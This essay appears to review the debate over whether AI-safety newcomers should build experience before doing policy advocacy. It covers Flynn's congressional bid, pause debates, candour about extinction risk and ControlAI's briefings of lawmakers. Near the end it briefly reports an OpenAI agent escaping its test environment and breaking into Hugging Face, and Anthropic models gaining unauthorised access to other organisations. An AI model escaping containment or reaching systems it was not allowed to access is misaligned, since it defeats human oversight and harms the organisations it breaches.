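The clearest case of haste is Flynn's own. In 2022, five years after advising others to wait, he ran for Congress in Oregon's new sixth district, with pandemic prevention as his main cause. He had long experience of AI policy but was new to electoral politics. Donors aligned with effective altruism made his one of the best-funded primary campaigns in US history, according to *EA shouldn't try to exercise direct political power* (2022), but he received about half as many votes as the winner, Andrea Salinas. In *Some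 potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid*, Daniel Eth (2022) blamed several avoidable weaknesses. Flynn had few local political connections, had little practice in talking like a politician, and had voted in only two of the previous 30 elections. A local Democratic organiser replied that fewer than ten Oregonians outside Flynn's family seemed to have donated to his campaign, compared with over 750 for Salinas.

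Eth thought that Flynn would probably have won if he had prepared by holding local office first. Eth still agreed with the decision to run, because seats open rarely and the movement learned a lot from the attempt. Lasting harm is hard to find. Hostile coverage concentrated on Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency money and Flynn's thin ties to Oregon, and Eth saw little damage to effective altruism. But he had donated to the campaign and was writing just after the vote, before FTX collapsed, so his verdict may be a little generous. *To those who contributed to Carrick Flynn in Oregon CD-6*, an appeal for donations to Salinas, warned that the money spent on Flynn had made her more likely to lose the general election, but she won.

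In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service. A congressional watchdog called the arrangement a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that speculative dangers might crowd out other concerns during the one short spell of attention he thought Congress would give AI. Horizon replied that it pursued no particular policy goals and did not screen fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk, and Open Philanthropy denied that money motivated it.

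Many of the fellows were doing what the caution norm recommends by learning how government works from inside it, under senior staff, so haste was not the problem. The critics objected to the funding and to how little of it was visible. Politico also described an email in which Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the think tank RAND who had worked in the White House, circulated a proposal to license advanced AI and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the document was not final. 80,000 Hours advises people who are unsure about reputational risks to consider sharing work privately. Alstott did more or less that, and in the press it looked like secrecy. Anyone following the precautions should therefore also be open about who is paying.

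The story lasted, much as 80,000 Hours' account of first impressions would predict. Within days, Fortune (2023) told readers that the organisation was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later repeated the watchdog's criticism. In September 2026, the Fox News report *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026) connected Open Philanthropy's main funder with what critics called a coordinated campaign of "doomerism".

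By then the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism by name. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Trump's adviser David Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Scribner traced the attacks to leading industry figures' calls for slower AI development. Forlini included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among those who had given warnings, and said the administration feared losing ground to China and unsettling the stock market. Restraint by newcomers would have changed neither the warnings nor those motives. Hostile posts did also use the support that some ordinary members of the movement had expressed for open borders. But consulting experts on AI policy would not have prevented that, because those members were not talking about AI.

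The attacks may yet make AI safety a partisan cause, as Hilton feared, but they had not done so by that autumn. Forlini reported that anti-AI sentiment seems to have grown after the administration's campaign began. On 16 September, the day after Scribner's article appeared, House members of both parties were asking their leaders to advance AI guardrails, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026).

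## The case that caution became timidity, and the replies

The advice to learn first dates from a time when few officials wanted to hear about AI. That changed soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and the heads of several leading AI companies signed it. By then congressional staff were eager to meet almost anyone who could explain large language models.

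Some critics in these years thought the caution norm had always been a mistake, while others thought it had made sense in 2017 but no longer did. The two groups often wanted the same things in 2023, but they would have given newcomers different advice in 2017.

### Slowing AI down

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, thought the mistake was old. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022), Grace observed that people who feared AI might kill everyone had spent 15 years trying to design a safe superintelligence, yet dismissed slowing the development of dangerous AI as unrealistic. Grace tentatively favoured some efforts to slow AI, but mainly wanted people to consider them before ruling them out.

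Some of the silence was deliberate. Grace quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, who wrote in August 2022 that he had avoided connecting human extinction with the AI companies and had "told others not to", for fear of alienating them. This went further than Flynn's advice to hold back proposals, because it meant holding back a warning.

People also dismissed slowing AI development because they expected somebody less careful to build it first. Grace examined this with a small game in which two players each decide whether to build. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other, so building is always the better choice. This changes if any building brings a 50% chance that both players lose all 10 units they each have. If the other player holds back, a player loses 1 unit on average by building and nothing by holding back. If the other player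 builds, a player loses 6 on average by building too and 10 by holding back. Each player now does best by copying the other, so a credible promise to hold back could be worth more than speed.

With these payoffs, building is always the better choice if the chance of disaster is below 45%, and never the better choice if it is above 90%. Grace made the numbers up, and extinction is presumably far worse than losing 10 units. A larger loss would lower the 45% threshold but not the 90% one, because once the other player builds, the risk of disaster is the same whether or not one builds too. But people who say that a slowdown would lose the race rarely state the numbers they are relying on.

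Grace also thought that slowing an activity down takes less understanding than steering it. Ill-informed regulation often slows things down, usually by accident. If Grace is right, a newcomer campaigning for a slowdown can do without much of the strategic clarity that Flynn was waiting for.

This last step is the most doubtful, because it matters who slows down. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, replied that public pressure might lead to limits on computing power that restrict companies with safety teams but not those that say they are only building tools. Nora Belrose developed the point in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, written for a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2023. Belrose argued that safety researchers learn from working with the most capable models, so a pause would deprive them of feedback. Belrose also argued that chips would keep improving during the pause,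 so developers could make a sudden jump in capability when it ended. Unless every important country joined, the least careful researchers would move to countries that had not.

Matthew Barnett, in the same debate, worried that a pause might never end. Scientists soon lifted the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, but moratoria on human cloning became lasting bans. Barnett thought that campaigning in general terms for a pause made an indefinite one more likely, and that over-regulation could deprive people of most of AI's benefits.

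No general pause has happened, so neither prediction has been tested. Belrose's argument is strongest against a pause in one country, which isn't what pause advocates now ask for. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a participant's account of a gathering of the campaign group PauseAI, lists a treaty between the US and China to halt frontier AI among the group's main demands. But campaigners who ask for a treaty may get a national law instead, and Belrose's objections would then apply in full.

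Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's US organisation, argued on the other side of the 2023 debate that AI safety organisations had relied on quietly persuading insiders and neglected public pressure, even though the public was already inclined to slow AI down. In pause advocates' view, waiting also harms people, because each year of preparation leaves them exposed to a danger they never agreed to. klevanoff had made a milder version of this point in 2017. The argument is a good reply to anyone who treats doing nothing as the safe default, but it doesn't show that a given campaign would reduce the danger, which is what Belrose and Barnett dispute.

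PauseAI has kept some of the preparation the norm recommends, though in a much shorter form. The conference programme included lobbying training before participants met congressional staff.

### Candour and credibility

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, objected to the norm on moral grounds. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), they accused many people in AI safety of privately wanting AI development to stop while publicly backing milder measures to seem reasonable. They argued that this misleads officials and voters about what informed people believe, and makes anyone who speaks plainly look like a crank. Their objection would have applied equally in 2017, so they clearly reject this part of the norm rather than just thinking it outdated.

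Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a more practical argument in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He said listeners take their cue from the speaker, so someone who seems embarrassed to mention extinction teaches them that the belief is embarrassing, while someone who treats it as a serious and fairly obvious danger is taken more seriously. On this view, years of moderate talk can damage the credibility they were meant to build, because an official who has come to trust a moderate adviser may feel misled when the adviser finally mentions extinction.

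The best reply is that much of the silence was honest, because people can't be hiding a view they haven't settled on. The veterans whom Muehlhauser consulted before 2021 could not agree on whether faster or slower progress was better. Choosing which beliefs to raise first is also different from lying about them. An adviser who talks about cyberattacks in a first meeting and superintelligence in a third has deceived nobody, provided the adviser answers truthfully if an official asks about superintelligence in the first meeting.

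But Yudkowsky's remark shows that some people did have a view and kept it quiet, and insiders can't easily tell whether a colleague is silent out of doubt or for tactical reasons. That does some damage even if nobody lies, because newcomers may mistake an adviser's tactical silence for doubt.

### Researchers and advocates

Jason Green-Lowe led the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group. *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk* reports that Green-Lowe and a colleague had met more than 50 congressional staffers. In a seven-part series posted in 2025 under the name Mass_Driver, Green-Lowe argued that the field was producing far more ideas than it could deliver to anyone with power.

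Green-Lowe's evidence was a headcount of staff at organisations working on US AI governance, based on their public websites with some help from LinkedIn. People were sorted by job title, with a "fellow" or "policy analyst" counted as a researcher and a "communications director" or "government relations associate" as an advocate. Green-Lowe divided managers and support staff between the two groups according to what their organisations did. The totals were 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 to 1. Even after a generous allowance for researchers who do some advocacy, the ratio was almost 3 to 1.

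Green-Lowe left out the Center for AI Policy's ten staff, who were likely to lose their jobs because most of the field's large donors had refused to fund them. Counting them as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. Green-Lowe plainly had an interest in the conclusion and did not publish the list of names, which makes the count hard to check. Still, the imbalance is large enough that it would remain even if the count misclassified many people.

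A more serious problem is that the count excludes government employees, on the grounds that they are not supposed to advocate particular policies. It therefore omits from both columns many of the people who followed the caution norm, learned how government works and took a job there. The figures show how people outside government divide their time, but give little evidence about whether the recommended route produces influence.

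Green-Lowe explained why the ratio matters by comparing it to the ratio of surveyors to builders. One surveyor is useful to a thousand builders, but one builder with five surveyors will not build many houses. Unlike a survey, a good paper can help every advocate, including those who start work years later. But Green-Lowe thought most of the research was too abstract for that, because it typically did not discuss any particular law.

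García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, agrees that advocacy urgently needs more people but puts less weight on the ratio. García Martínez works for ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligent AI, and regards research as a necessary first step that eventually yields less than talking to lawmakers. This criticizes people who spend too long on research, and it would have been compatible with Flynn's advice in 2017. García Martínez also cites Green-Lowe's count of 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024. Most of those companies lobby on much besides AI, but the comparison with 56 advocates is still striking.

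The strongest defence of the researchers is that lawmakers ask for concrete proposals. Many of the staff who met Akash Wasil, whose trip to Washington is described below, wanted to see draft legislation, and he had none. One reader of Wasil's account knew of somebody who had been gaining influence in government but left to do research because the AI governance community had almost nothing for them to propose. Another reader, however, thought ChatGPT had done more than any research to produce the proposals of 2023, because officials suddenly began asking for them.

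### Wasil's meetings in Washington

*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a December 2023 dialogue between Akash Wasil and hath, gives the most detailed account of a newcomer who did not wait. Wasil described 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June of that year. Wasil had begun working on AI governance at CAIS only in March, and had little policy experience beyond some political writing and events at university.

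Wasil first consulted 10 to 20 people in AI governance, most of whom had never spoken to congressional staff. Most found the idea important, neglected and confusing. Several were in favour, especially if Wasil used certain tactics, and one fairly prominent person asked Wasil not to go. Wasil also read about Congress, rehearsed with policymakers and asked them for blunt criticism, got approval from CAIS, and planned to hold a few meetings before deciding whether to arrange more. Wasil lacked the years of training that 80,000 Hours recommends, but otherwise followed a procedure close to its advice. If one objection had been enough to stop the project, as in the spoiler case, the meetings would not have happened.

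Staff were more open-minded than Wasil had expected. Few had firm opinions about AI, many were grateful for answers to basic questions, and some said they were already worried about extinction. About 10% of offices were thinking of introducing legislation or playing a central part in another office's bill. Two staffers introduced Wasil to members of Congress. Wasil thought most of the trip's value came from finding about four staffers, three Democrats and one Republican, who cared a great deal about extinction risk and were in a position to help with a bill.

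Wasil pointed out that staff are supposed to be kind to visitors and would not tell anyone that a meeting had lowered their opinion of AI safety. A commenter who had worked in Washington wrote that the least powerful offices are the easiest to visit and that part of a staffer's job is to make people feel heard. If so, visitors should expect friendly meetings whether or not the meetings do any good. The same commenter admitted trying policy work there in 2018 and doing badly for lack of social skill. People seldom publish such failures, so the published accounts will make newcomers look more successful than they are.

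Wasil did notice one downside to the meetings. Rumours spread that the trip had been unilateral, and Wasil regretted not circulating a document that set out the reasoning, the risks and the people consulted. Wasil objected more to how people applied the norm than to the norm itself. Wasil accepted that inept newcomers could weaken existing work, but found Washington's AI safety community too dismissive of new efforts and too vague about what might go wrong. That culture also discouraged directness. Wasil had usually mentioned loss of control over AI as one item in a longer list, and would emphasise it more another time.

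### ControlAI in Westminster

ControlAI's campaign is larger and is a better test of Soares's claim about candour. García Martínez held 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 of them with UK parliamentarians in person and the rest with their staff. ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it began. It asked each parliamentarian to support a short statement whose first sentence mentions the risk of extinction from AI.

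ControlAI showed a draft to several MPs and staffers, who all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing that word, but more than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026. This is unusually good evidence because informed people made a clear prediction beforehand and were wrong. A newcomer who had followed their advice would have removed the word.

However, the statement is milder than ControlAI's own position. It attributes the warning about extinction to Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads, and calls on the government to keep a promise to regulate the most powerful systems. ControlAI went on to argue for prohibition as parliamentarians learned more about the subject. That resembles the gradual approach that defenders of moderation recommend, although García Martínez insists on never changing the message to suit the audience.

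In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza and a co-author report that the campaign had reached 125 supporters by 5 May 2026. About three full-time staff had held more than 160 meetings, and 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. The two compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranked it among the fastest at gaining supporters, at about 94 parliamentarians a year. They belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and they disclose the conflict of interest.

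The comparison somewhat overstates ControlAI's success. It counts from December 2024, and counting from García Martínez's first briefings in September lowers the rate to about 75 a year. The campaign closest to it in speed, a 2011 push for a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year. Fewer than 50 of ControlAI's 125 supporters were MPs, and the others sat in the House of Lords or the devolved legislatures. But the referendum already had wide public support and well-connected organisers, while hardly any legislator anywhere had publicly endorsed a warning about extinction from AI.

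*Superintelligent AI* gives ControlAI's latest totals as more than 400 lawmakers briefed in the UK, the US, Canada and Germany, with over 125 supporters in the UK and over 30 in Canada. *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) put the number of lawmakers briefed at 279 in March.

Besides gathering signatures, the campaign has produced a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI. ControlAI drafted it, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026, though Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills very rarely become law. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to support the bill, and that the government replied that it was not the right approach. The Commons chamber was due to hold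 its first debate on regulating advanced AI on 19 November, according to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026).

We can't tell from this how many of these politicians would have become supporters anyway. García Martínez attributes part of the change to deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development, and people who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the email. ControlAI could find out more by choosing at random which politicians to approach first and comparing them with those not yet approached. Even that comparison would miss slower harms, such as one party coming to see AI safety as the other's cause. So far there is little sign of this in Westminster, where supporters come from several parties.

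Defenders of working inside institutions can point out that ControlAI has barely reached ministers. lgonza and a co-author found at least 530 meetings about AI between UK ministers and industry from late 2024 to late 2025, but only about one with ControlAI. Backbenchers can force a debate, but ministers and their officials write most laws.

### Whether the time has come

A critic can accept everything Flynn and Muehlhauser wrote and still conclude that people who have been saving their credibility since 2017 should now speak up unless they have a good reason to wait. Muehlhauser wanted people to build credibility for a "crunch time" that he thought might begin as early as 2025. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Smalley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*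 that Anthropic then warned that its own models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations.

Lawmakers are ready to listen. The new caucus has 26 founding members in the House of Representatives, seven of them Republicans, and plans to seek outside experts. In an exit poll, more than half of voters in the November midterms said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily with them. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, read this as a mandate to act. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI by 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

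One case from September supports both sides. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill, and LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that people close to the talks said an Anthropic researcher's resignation was a large part of the motive. Speaking out seems to have achieved more than another year of quiet work would have. But senators presumably paid attention because the researcher had worked at Anthropic, which gave them the kind of credibility that the norm's proponents told people to acquire.

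The argument is less compelling for someone just starting out. In 2023 Wasil could help an office by explaining which companies build the most advanced AI. Congressional staff must now choose between a full licensing system and lighter forms of testing, and a visitor who can't explain the difference has less to offer. Barnett's worry about over-regulation also matters more once lawmakers intend to regulate, because mistakes in a bill are then more likely to become law. Someone who can find those mistakes may do more good than one more person asking Congress to act. If any of the three bills passes, the new regulator will also need staff who understand both AI and government.
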